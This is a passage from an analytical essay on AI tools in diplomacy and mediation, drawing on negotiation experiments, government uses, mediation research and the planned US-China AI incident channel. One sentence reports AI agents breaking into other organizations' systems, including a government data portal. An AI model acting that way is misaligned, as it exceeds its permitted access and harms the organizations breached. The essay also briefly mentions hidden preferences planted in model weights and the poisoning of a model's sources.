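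Negotiators found this more useful than being told what to do. But they all used ChatGPT first, so practice may explain part of the preference. They also tolerated occasional mistakes, because they already check information with colleagues. One said that advice to seek public support might suit an American charity but would fail in Japan, where people distrust nonprofits. Templates don't cover parts of the job such as the weeks another negotiator spent drinking tea with a counterpart before he was ready to discuss anything of substance.

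In September 2026 the group published a much larger experiment, *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026). The 800 participants, who were recruited online and were mostly not professional negotiators, received 15 documents about a humanitarian case and prepared in one of four ways: without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, with templates an AI had already filled in, or with empty templates they filled in by talking to an AI. People with any kind of AI covered more of what a good preparation should contain, and those with templates covered more than those with only a chatbot. The two kinds of template worked about equally well, but filling in an empty one with an AI took less effort than reading a completed one.

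People who used AI with templates were no better at covering the risks of the packages they might propose than people who used the chatbot. They also seldom asked the AI to check or challenge its analysis. Professionals told the researchers that checking makes an AI's mistakes tolerable, but less experienced people using the same tool may not check. No one in the experiment went on to negotiate, and thorough preparation can still lead to a bad deal.

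### MOVE 37

Harvard's Belfer Center, which studies international security, has a project called MOVE 37 on AI for diplomats. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 panel on the project. The team divides a negotiator's work into research, analysis, strategy and the talks themselves, and plans tools for each. The planned tools include agents that search for information, checks on sources, live transcription and translation, and a display that tracks each country's position.

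Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official on the panel, said that AI could have helped her staff map where each country stood when 193 countries negotiated a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Her staff had to deal with 55,000 comments. Such tools would suit this task because much of it is clerical, and mistakes are relatively easy to find by checking the original comments.

The project has produced prototypes, and the team held a briefing with a demonstration in April 2026. The project appears to have been renamed, since its web page now describes a Computational Statecraft Project with nearly the same aims. According to the Belfer Center's *Computational Statecraft*, the project is developing tools, guidelines for institutions, and ways to bring AI agents into important decisions. There is no public evidence yet that diplomats have reached a better agreement by using its tools.

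### What governments have disclosed

The best-documented user is Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, a retired eye surgeon who built his own assistant from existing software. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*, Balakrishnan (2026) explains that he was visiting 12 countries that month and needed to know about each one's economy, history and leaders. The assistant helps him look up facts, and it drafts briefs, speeches and answers to parliamentary questions. It runs on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory and answers him over WhatsApp.

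He protects it by giving it only public material. He said a hacker would get his phone number and some summaries of foreign policy. This is sensible, but it means the assistant can't weigh a confidential offer or estimate how far Singapore should give way. He describes a research assistant and does not claim that it has advised him on the terms of an agreement.

Russia's deputy prime minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said in November 2026 that he had used AI to prepare a speech, according to АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026). The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* urges the US State Department to build a secure system for all its staff. It lists drafting speeches, sorting emails to consulates and simulating negotiations among the tasks AI can do for diplomats, but this is weak evidence of what any particular embassy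 does.

AI has also helped negotiators on the same side agree with each other. In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn and used AI to organize their priorities and look for shared positions, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). Such talks resemble the domestic half of Putnam's two-level game and could likewise make a deal with other countries easier or harder to reach.

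Governments probably also use AI in other ways that they keep secret. Enthusiasm for AI in government is a poor guide to how well it works. At the MOVE 37 panel, Robyn Scott, who runs a training company for public servants, cited a survey of 5,000 of them in which more than 90% saw great potential in AI but only 26% said they understood their own country's ethical rules for it. She added that many pilot projects are never systematically evaluated.

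### What Kirill Dmitriev said

Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's investment envoy and a frequent contact of the American negotiators on Ukraine, told a Moscow conference in November 2026 that AI "certainly helps prepare for negotiations". TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks* quotes him as saying that a user can show an AI a possible diplomatic agreement and get its thoughts, then ask, "How can this agreement better reflect Russia's stance", and how it could address Russia's concerns with stronger arguments. He praised Russian models in particular. He also said that people must check the results every time and that leaving everything to AI would be dangerous.

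Reports differ on whether he was describing his own practice. UNN's *Putin’s representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* presents the remarks as an admission that he uses AI to work on an agreement with Ukraine, but it quotes only the general question about Russia's position. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* notes that he did not specify whether he had used AI to prepare for negotiations, and the Romanian outlet Gândul makes the same point about the Ukraine talks. TASS's wording supports the more cautious reports.

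АПН mentions that Dmitriev had earlier described conversations with Grok, an American model, about Russia. He therefore seems to use AI, but there is no public evidence that Russia has used it in the Ukraine talks.

Negotiators have always asked their lawyers and aides the question he described. CSIS had done much the same for the other side when it asked an LLM to revise its draft peace agreement in Ukraine's favor. The remarks matter mainly because in them a senior envoy describes AI as an adviser to his own government, while much of the research on agreement studies AI that serves all sides at once.

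### An adviser for one side and a mediator for both

The same LLM could be an adviser that takes instructions from one government or a shared mediator that has to serve both. The AI is an adviser when Balakrishnan asks about another country's history, or when Dmitriev's imagined user asks for a draft that suits Russia better.

Advisers could still prevent wars, especially those that begin with a misjudgment. In the earlier example, where each side loses 0.1 by fighting, A overrates its chance of winning and insists on at least 0.65 of the territory, while B concedes at most 0.6. Suppose the true chance is 0.6 and A's adviser persuades it of this. A will now accept any share above 0.5, so the two can settle between 0.5 and 0.6. This works even if B has no adviser and doesn't know that A has one. A also has a selfish reason to listen, because it avoids a war that would probably have gone worse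 than it expected.

Accurate advice can also cause a war. Suppose instead that both governments think A has a 0.5 chance of winning, and would accept any settlement between 0.4 and 0.6. A's adviser then studies secret weapons tests and correctly concludes that the chance is 0.75. A now insists on at least 0.65, while B, which doesn't know about the tests, still won't concede more than 0.6. If a mediator convinced both governments that the chance was 0.75, they could settle anywhere between 0.65 and 0.85. But A would have to let the mediator use the secret test results, and B would have to believe a forecast that meant giving up more territory.

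Better bluffing is also a danger. In the example about private information, B has a high cost of war in 60 cases out of 100. If A thinks a high cost is more likely than a low one, it demands 0.9, which only a high-cost B accepts. Otherwise it demands 0.7, which B accepts whatever its cost. Suppose a high-cost B always pretends to have a low cost, but so badly that A sees through it half the time. A then demands 0.9 from 30 of the 60 bluffers, and they accept. In the remaining 70 cases, B's cost is high in 30 and low in 40, so A demands 0.7 and nobody fights.

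If every B has an AI that makes its bluff perfect, and A knows it, A can no longer tell any of the 100 cases apart. It demands 0.9 from all of them, and 40 end in war. The bluffers also do worse, because they all keep 0.1, whereas before half of them kept 0.3. Each B still has a reason to get the AI, because a better bluff helps as long as A doesn't expect it. A could use its own AI to detect bluffs, which would lower the risk of war again, but nobody knows whether AI would improve faster at bluffing or at detecting bluffs.

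An AI adviser might also help a government find trades that benefit both sides, which even a selfish government would want. But the adviser has to guess the other side's priorities, and in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, an AI adviser added almost nothing to joint gains.

How AI affects a negotiation depends a lot on what the user asks. A government that keeps asking how a draft could favor it more may end up demanding so much that the other side would rather fight than accept, and if both governments do this, their drafts will move further apart. The same software could also identify which of Russia's concerns Ukraine could meet while giving up the least, and a well-designed adviser would provide that analysis without being asked.

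Diplomats may also use AI to rehearse for crises. Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects programs to simulate leaders such as Putin and Xi Jinping so that diplomats can test their responses, according to WBGO (2025). Rehearsal could correct a misjudgment if the simulation is accurate, but if the simulated Putin is as agreeable as LLMs usually are, diplomats will learn to expect concessions that the real Putin won't make.

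Unequal access would make these problems worse. At the MOVE 37 panel, an audience member asked how AI would affect the balance of power when some countries have much more data than others. The project's director, Michael McQuade, acknowledged that the tools could give their users an advantage and widen information gaps unless many countries had them. Ramos argued that developers should build tools that help negotiators understand rather than beat one another, but a foreign ministry that pays for the software may well want it to help beat the other side.

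### What rival governments would have to trust

A government can choose its own AI adviser, but both sides have to accept a shared mediator. None of the cases above involves two hostile governments confiding in the same AI. Before doing so, each government would need to know who built the system, where their data is stored, who can inspect it and how it is protected from tampering.

Martin Wählisch, who formerly led an innovation team at the UN, warns in a Belfer Center discussion that technology companies may unintentionally build their own interests into mediation tools. A model's nationality is another obstacle. Dmitriev's praise for Russian models suggests that Moscow would hesitate to disclose its negotiating limits to an American one, and Washington would presumably feel the same about a Russian one. A model from a third country might be easier to accept. The MOVE 37 panel mentioned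 a Swiss model trained on more than 100 languages, which might also reduce the Western bias negotiators complained about.

Rivals can sometimes share a machine without trusting its maker, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the 1963 hotline. They encrypted their messages with commercial equipment from Norway, an American ally. The Soviets could accept this because the secrecy of the messages depended on random keys, which each government made itself and delivered through its embassy. An LLM has no comparable feature, because its behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training, and whoever trained it could have hidden a preference in them.

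Ma and colleagues suggest running models on an organization's own computers so that no outside company receives confidential files. This suits an AI that advises one side. But if two governments shared an AI mediator, neither would accept keeping it in the other's foreign ministry. They could put the computer in a neutral country, disconnect it from the internet and have guards from both sides watch the room. They could also agree to destroy its records afterward, but each would still worry that someone had made a copy.

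Inspection conflicts with confidentiality, because a government that could read everything the machine processed would also read what its rival had told the machine in caucus. One solution is to let both governments examine the model before the talks, test it on invented disputes with the countries' names swapped, and then seal it. Each could record a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Checking the fingerprint later would show that nobody had replaced the model since the inspection, though it would not reveal a bias that both teams had missed.

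A rival could also corrupt the model's sources instead of the model itself, for example by planting false reports about troop movements on websites the model relies on. When an audience member at the MOVE 37 panel asked about such attacks, Ramos replied that users would have to keep testing the AI against reality. In a negotiation, each government could submit its own documents and challenge the other's, but some of the most important evidence would be too secret to submit.

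Governments would need much less trust to share a program that only compares the Russian and English versions of a draft treaty. Both sides already have the text, so there is nothing to leak, and each can check the result with its own translators.

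## How often human mediation has prevented or ended wars

Human mediators have worked in wars and crises for more than a century, and their results are the best available guide to what an AI mediator could do in similar disputes. An AI could be cheaper and faster than a human mediator, but the parties could still hide their intentions and break their promises. Political scientists judge mediators mainly by whether a dispute ended in an agreement and how long the agreement lasted.

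### Agreements now and relapses later

Much of this research uses data from the International Crisis Behavior project, which has catalogued nearly 500 crises since 1918. A situation counts as a crisis if leaders see a threat to basic values, have limited time to respond and think fighting has become more likely. *Mediating International Crises* reports that mediated crises in this catalogue ended in agreement more often than unmediated ones, and that tension tended to stay lower afterward.

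Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, studied crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that mediation helps the two sides find and accept a settlement in the short run. But it can also create artificial incentives to sign, and the agreement may be less durable than one the parties had reached alone once the mediator's influence fades and their demands change.

In the earlier example of misjudgment, A insists on at least 0.65 of a territory, and B will concede no more than 0.6. A rich mediator can close the gap by giving A aid worth 0.06 for every year it accepts 0.6. If the mediator's parliament cuts the aid five years later, and neither government has changed its mind about who would win a war, A will want 0.65 again.

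A fragile agreement can be better than none. As an invented example, suppose that 40 of 100 crises end in agreement without a mediator and 10 of those agreements later fail, so 30 hold. If mediation raised the number of agreements to 60 and 24 of them failed, 36 would hold. Beardsley seems to accept the general point. The National's review of his later book, *The Mediation Dilemma*, criticizes him for speaking favorably of letting armies learn from the battlefield, but notes his concession that mediation can be the better choice even when the long-term prospects are grim.

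The mediator's style also affects the outcome. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three styles. A facilitator carries messages and helps the parties understand each other, a formulator proposes terms, and a manipulator uses aid or threats to change what the parties stand to gain or lose. Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the parties signed a formal agreement, while facilitation did the most to reduce tension lastingly. Social Science Space's *The study of conflict mediation by political scientists* (2012) summarizes a similar result from Beardsley's book, in which the trade-off between early and lasting peace is greatest when the mediator uses heavy leverage.

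An AI can facilitate talks and propose terms, but it has no aid or military force of its own. Based on these results, it would help least when the parties need pressure to sign any agreement, and perhaps more afterward. But mediators may save bribes and threats for the most stubborn disputes, in which case the agreements would have been fragile whatever style of mediation was used.

### Which disputes get a mediator

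That last possibility is an example of selection, the main difficulty in this field. Suppose that 50 of 100 crises are easy, with an 80% chance of ending peacefully, and the other 50 are hard, with a 20% chance. Mediators take on 40 easy crises and 10 hard ones and have no effect. Their crises will still end peacefully 68% of the time, compared with 32% for the rest. If they had taken 10 easy crises and 40 hard ones, they would seem to be doing harm.

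In *Politics by Means Other than War* (Beardsley, 2006), a doctoral dissertation, most of the evidence suggests that governments accept mediation when a dispute is manageable enough for success to be likely. They also accept it for devious reasons, such as gaining time to rearm. Mediators therefore get some promising disputes and some in which a government is insincere.

Beardsley's example of a promising dispute is the one between Egypt and Israel, which US President Jimmy Carter mediated at Camp David in 1978. By Beardsley's count the two countries had already fought five wars, and they had learned how much harm another would do. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had visited Jerusalem in 1977, at great risk to his standing among Arabs. Both governments also stood to lose a good deal if they alienated Washington. At the other extreme is the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1998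 to 2002, which involved seven states and several rebel groups. The UN, the European Union and various African mediators failed there before South Africa succeeded after several rounds. Mediation is less effective in general than Camp David alone suggests, though probably more effective than Congo alone does.

Gartner and Bercovitch (2006) argued in *Overcoming Obstacles to Peace* that mediators tend to get the harder disputes, which would explain why so many mediated settlements are short-lived. This explanation may hold for some sets of disputes and not others, so the correction a researcher needs to make depends on the set being studied.

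The usual correction estimates two equations together. One predicts which crises get a mediator, from features such as the balance of power and the number of parties, and the other predicts how the crises end. If crises that got a mediator despite a low predicted chance also ended better than predicted, the researcher attributes part of their success to something unmeasured, such as a private wish to settle, which reduces the estimated effect of mediation. The method works best when the researcher can find a factor that affects whether a mediator comes but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. An election that keeps a likely mediator at home might qualify, though critics can nearly always suggest another way it could affect the outcome.

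With such corrections, Beardsley still found that mediation was an effective way to reach a peaceful settlement. Several factors that had seemed irrelevant, including the type of mediator and the balance of power, also mattered. Mediation worked best when the mediator had ample resources and was willing to use every tactic, and when the parties weren't merely stalling. These findings are encouraging for mediation in general, but less so for software because it lacks those resources.

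*Pain, pressure and political cover* (Beardsley, 2010) explores another reason for leaders to accept a mediator. A president who has to make an unpopular concession can say that a respected outsider recommended it. It is unclear whether an angry parliament would be satisfied to hear that an AI model had proposed the concession. I expect this to depend on how the public already felt about the model and which country's company had built it.

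Selection bias will also affect the first trials of AI mediators in real disputes. Governments will presumably try them where little is at stake and a deal is near, so early successes would be very weak evidence that AI could help mediate a crisis over Taiwan.

### Guarantees in civil wars

Most of the evidence about guarantees comes from civil wars, which are more numerous than wars between states. Walter's *Committing to Peace* covers civil wars that began between 1940 and 1992. The parties signed a bargain in about 62% of negotiations, but they carried out a settlement in only about a third of all negotiations.

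Walter's explanation is the commitment problem. To end a civil war, rebels usually have to give up their weapons and territory, and afterward they can't punish a government that breaks its word. Walter found that combatants almost always went back to war unless a third party enforced or verified the transition. With that help, negotiations almost always succeeded, whatever the combatants' goals, ideology or ethnicity.

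Fortna (2008), in *Does Peacekeeping Work?*, concluded that peacekeepers tend to go to the more difficult cases. After allowing for this, she estimated that they reduce the risk of another war by more than half. Her result doesn't prove Walter's explanation, but it is evidence against the simplest version of the objection that outsiders send troops where peace already looks likely.

In *The Peacekeeping-Peacemaking Dilemma*, Greig and Diehl (2005) asked whether peacekeepers help the parties reach an agreement. Peacekeepers might build enough trust for talks, or they might make a stalemate so bearable that nobody bothers to settle. The results for long rivalries and civil wars generally favored the second view. Cyprus fits it well, since UN troops have been there since 1964 and the island is still divided. Walter, however, asked whether outsiders help the parties carry out an agreement, and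 troops could easily be essential for that even if they make an agreement harder to reach.

AI could help with the verification described in Walter's finding, since software can monitor a deal, but it can't enforce one. A rebel commander deciding whether to disarm will also want to know who would protect his village from the army.

*Anchoring the Peace* (Nilsson, 2012) found that peace agreements signed after the Cold War were 64% less likely to fail if they included civil society groups, such as churches, unions and women's organizations. If an agreement without these groups had a 10% risk of failing each year, the risk for one that included them would be 3.6%. Over five years, that would mean a 17% chance of failure instead of 41%. The association was particularly strong in countries that weren't democracies.

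Advocates of inclusion often cite this figure, but it should be read with caution. Civic groups are not included in peace agreements at random, and the governments and rebels who include them may already be more serious about peace. Thania Paffenholz, who led a comparison of 40 peace and transition processes, has argued that influence matters more than presence, since a group that attends talks but cannot affect decisions changes little. Colombia shows that including civilians in talks does not guarantee wider public support. Victims of the war traveled to Havana to address the negotiators, yet 50.2% of voters rejected the resulting agreement in October 2016, and the government had to revise it and get it through Congress instead.

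Advocates can reply that the association is plausible because local groups notice violations early and can embarrass whoever commits them. That reasoning applies to groups with a formal part in an agreement, but it gives less support to citizen dialogues whose participants send in opinions and have no role afterward.

### Thirteen days at Camp David

The Camp David talks are the closest human counterpart to the way the Habermas Machine revises group statements. Carter, Sadat and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, spent September 5 to 17, 1978, at the American presidential retreat in Maryland. The first joint meetings went so badly that Carter kept Sadat and Begin apart for most of the remaining time.

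The Americans then worked from a single text. They wrote a draft and asked each delegation separately what was wrong with it, rather than whether the delegation accepted it. They revised the draft based on the answers and repeated the process. Roger Fisher and William Ury, who made this procedure famous in *Getting to Yes*, count some 23 drafts.

Asking Begin and Sadat to criticize an American draft made it easier for both to move toward agreement. Begin could object to a paragraph without offering anything in return, and Sadat only had to respond to an American proposal, never an Israeli one. Neither had to concede anything until the end, when each could compare one complete package with leaving without an agreement.

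Some of the solutions were purely matters of wording. Begin wouldn't allow the body of the text to include a UN resolution's phrase about the inadmissibility of acquiring territory by war, so the drafters referred to the resolution and attached it in full. The leaders couldn't agree on Jerusalem, so they stated their positions in separate letters. In another letter, Carter acknowledged that Begin would read "West Bank" as "Judea and Samaria". An LLM could plausibly have suggested any of these solutions within minutes.

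Other obstacles took more than careful wording to overcome. When Sadat packed to leave on the eleventh day, Carter went to his cabin and warned him that leaving would damage Egypt's relationship with the United States. Israel had to give up its airfields in Sinai, the desert peninsula it had captured from Egypt in 1967, and the Americans offered to help build two new ones inside Israel. Reaching a peace treaty still took six more months and a trip by Carter to both countries. In 1979 Congress approved $4.8 billion in aid to accompany the treaty, about $3 billion for Israel and $1.8 billion for Egypt, much of it in loans. American soldiers have served since 1982 in the force that monitors compliance with the treaty's limits in Sinai.

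Camp David allows a rough comparison of mediation with and without outside backing. The same people used the same method to write two frameworks, one for peace between Egypt and Israel and one for self-government in the West Bank and Gaza. The first became a treaty that has lasted 47 years. It gave Egypt its land and Israel a demilitarized buffer, and the United States supported it with money and observers. The second had no comparable backing, and the self-government it described never came about in the form the leaders had agreed. Within days, Carter and Begin disagreed about whether Begin had promised to stop building settlements for three months or until the talks on self-government ended.

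The comparison is imperfect because the Palestinians, whose future the second framework concerned, weren't at Camp David, and Begin cared far more about keeping the West Bank than about keeping Sinai. I think the drafting produced the deal and made it easier to accept, while aid and guarantees made it safe to carry out. If so, an AI could have done much of the work on the 23 drafts but very little of what followed.

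### Rivals with nuclear weapons

Catastrophic conflict most likely means war between nuclear powers, and very little of this evidence concerns them. Most crises in the catalogue involved states without nuclear weapons. Egypt had none at the time of the Camp David talks, though Israel probably did. Walter's and Nilsson's results are about civil wars, in which an outside power can send troops to protect the weaker side. No country could offer Russia or the United States comparable protection against the other.

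That leaves a handful of cases. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, UN Secretary-General U Thant sent public appeals that gave Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev a respectable way to hold his ships back, but the two governments settled the crisis directly. In 1999, after Pakistani forces had crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, President Clinton pressed Pakistan's prime minister to withdraw them, and he did. India's army was already winning, so it is hard to know how much Clinton's pressure contributed.

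Historians don't always know whether mediation took place. In May 2025 India and Pakistan exchanged air, missile and drone strikes for four days. President Trump announced a ceasefire and said the United States had mediated it, and Pakistan thanked him. India insisted that the two armies had arranged it directly, over the phone line between their directors of military operations. Both accounts may be partly right, since American pressure can lead two armies to talk directly. Whether a researcher records the ceasefire as mediated depends on whose account she believes.

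### Hotlines and the AI-incident channel

A hotline does less than a mediator, but a quick explanation is enough in some emergencies, such as the stray U-2 flight of 1962. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the Moscow–Washington line to tell the Soviet government that American planes heading toward the area were going to help the ship.

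A hotline is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even when someone answers, they may not believe a message such as "That was an accident", because an attacker would say the same thing.

The United States and China are now trying to set up such a line for AI accidents. Earlier talks went poorly. At a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two governments still agreed later that year to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

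In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create a bilateral channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into other organizations' systems, including an Australian government data portal, so the main risk the two leaders had in mind was no longer hypothetical. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was underway.

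The agreement did not settle how the channel would work. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) adds that the channel has no enforcement or verification, and groups it with the voluntary measures that the United States and the Soviet Union used to reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

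One of those measures, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, is a common model for the new line. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, describes how Washington and Moscow agreed on the centers in 1987 and still run them around the clock. The centers mostly handle routine notices, such as those for missile tests, which gives staff on both sides daily practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to. But politics can still disrupt routine exchanges. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty and stopped sending most of the notices the treaty required.

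Shortly before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he announced that the two leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

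By December 1 there was no public sign of a working line, a definition of an incident or a list of who would answer. That day China accused the United States of "smearing" its business environment, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami later that month. The delay isn't a failure yet, because ten weeks is a short time to set up such a system.

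### A worked estimate

Rough arithmetic can show how much an AI mediation tool might reduce the risk of war. Every figure here is invented. Suppose that a crisis has a 5% chance of becoming a war, that governments use the tool in 30% of crises, that 40% of the risk comes from causes the tool can touch, and that it removes 20% of that part. The chance of war is then

5% × (1 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2) = 4.88%.

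The drop is 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer war for every 830 crises. The catalogue of crises grows by roughly five a year, so the tool would prevent one war about every 170 years. If that war were between nuclear powers, preventing it could still be worth far more than the tool cost.

| Change to one figure | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| Governments use the tool in every crisis | 4.60% |
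| Governments use it in 5% of crises | 4.98% |
| 80% of the risk comes from causes it can touch | 4.76% |
| 10% of the risk does | 4.97% |
| The tool removes half of that part | 4.70% |
| The tool removes 5% of that part | 4.97% |
| The tool makes that part 10% worse | 5.06% |

With all three generous figures at once, the chance falls to 3%. The reduction also depends on the starting risk, since the same tool lowers a 1% chance of war by only 0.024 percentage points but a 20% chance by 0.48.

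The estimate also assumes that governments use the tool in average crises. If they used it in safer ones, with a 2% chance of war, the average risk across all crises would fall only from 5% to 4.95%.

Evidence for these inputs is very uneven. The starting risk has some basis because historians can count how many past crises became wars, though it has hardly any for nuclear rivals. Future use can only be guessed, because there is no public case of two hostile governments sharing an AI mediator. The theory of war identifies causes that a mediator can affect, such as misjudgment, but nobody has measured what share of the risk they account for. Evidence is weakest for how much of that share the tool removes, because studies of human mediators mostly measure agreements and relapses, and the experiments with AI measured outcomes such as whether a seller walked away from a dispute over a jersey.

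### What researchers could test instead

No experiment could check the 4.88% directly, because the world has had only about 500 crises in a century. Even if the tool were used in every crisis in one group and none in the other, researchers would need about 45,000 crises in each group to reliably detect a fall from 5% to 4.6%.

Tests of AI mediation can measure intermediate outcomes, and research on human mediators suggests which ones to choose. A signed agreement is a poor measure by itself, because the style of mediation that produced the most agreements wasn't the one that did the most for lasting calm. Better measures would include ceasefire violations a year later, or whether each side's estimate of the other's intentions had become more accurate.

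Mediation training can be tested in randomized trials even where people are at risk of violence. In *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?*, Blattman, Hartman and Blair (2014) studied a program in Liberia that taught residents to negotiate and mediate disputes. Of 246 towns, 86 were randomly chosen for the training. A year later, those towns had settled more of their land disputes and had less violence than the others, but they also had more unofficial punishment. A similar trial could give mediators in some towns an AI assistant while those in other towns worked as before. The results wouldn't transfer to nuclear powers, but they would come from disputes in which people could hurt each other.

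A drill is the natural way to test a crisis line. American and Chinese staff could receive an invented report that an AI agent had entered a power company's network, without being told whether the scripted cause was an accident or an attack. Observers would time how long the first accurate message took and record whether the other side believed it. They could then repeat the drill with a translation tool, or with logs that both governments had agreed in advance to accept as evidence.
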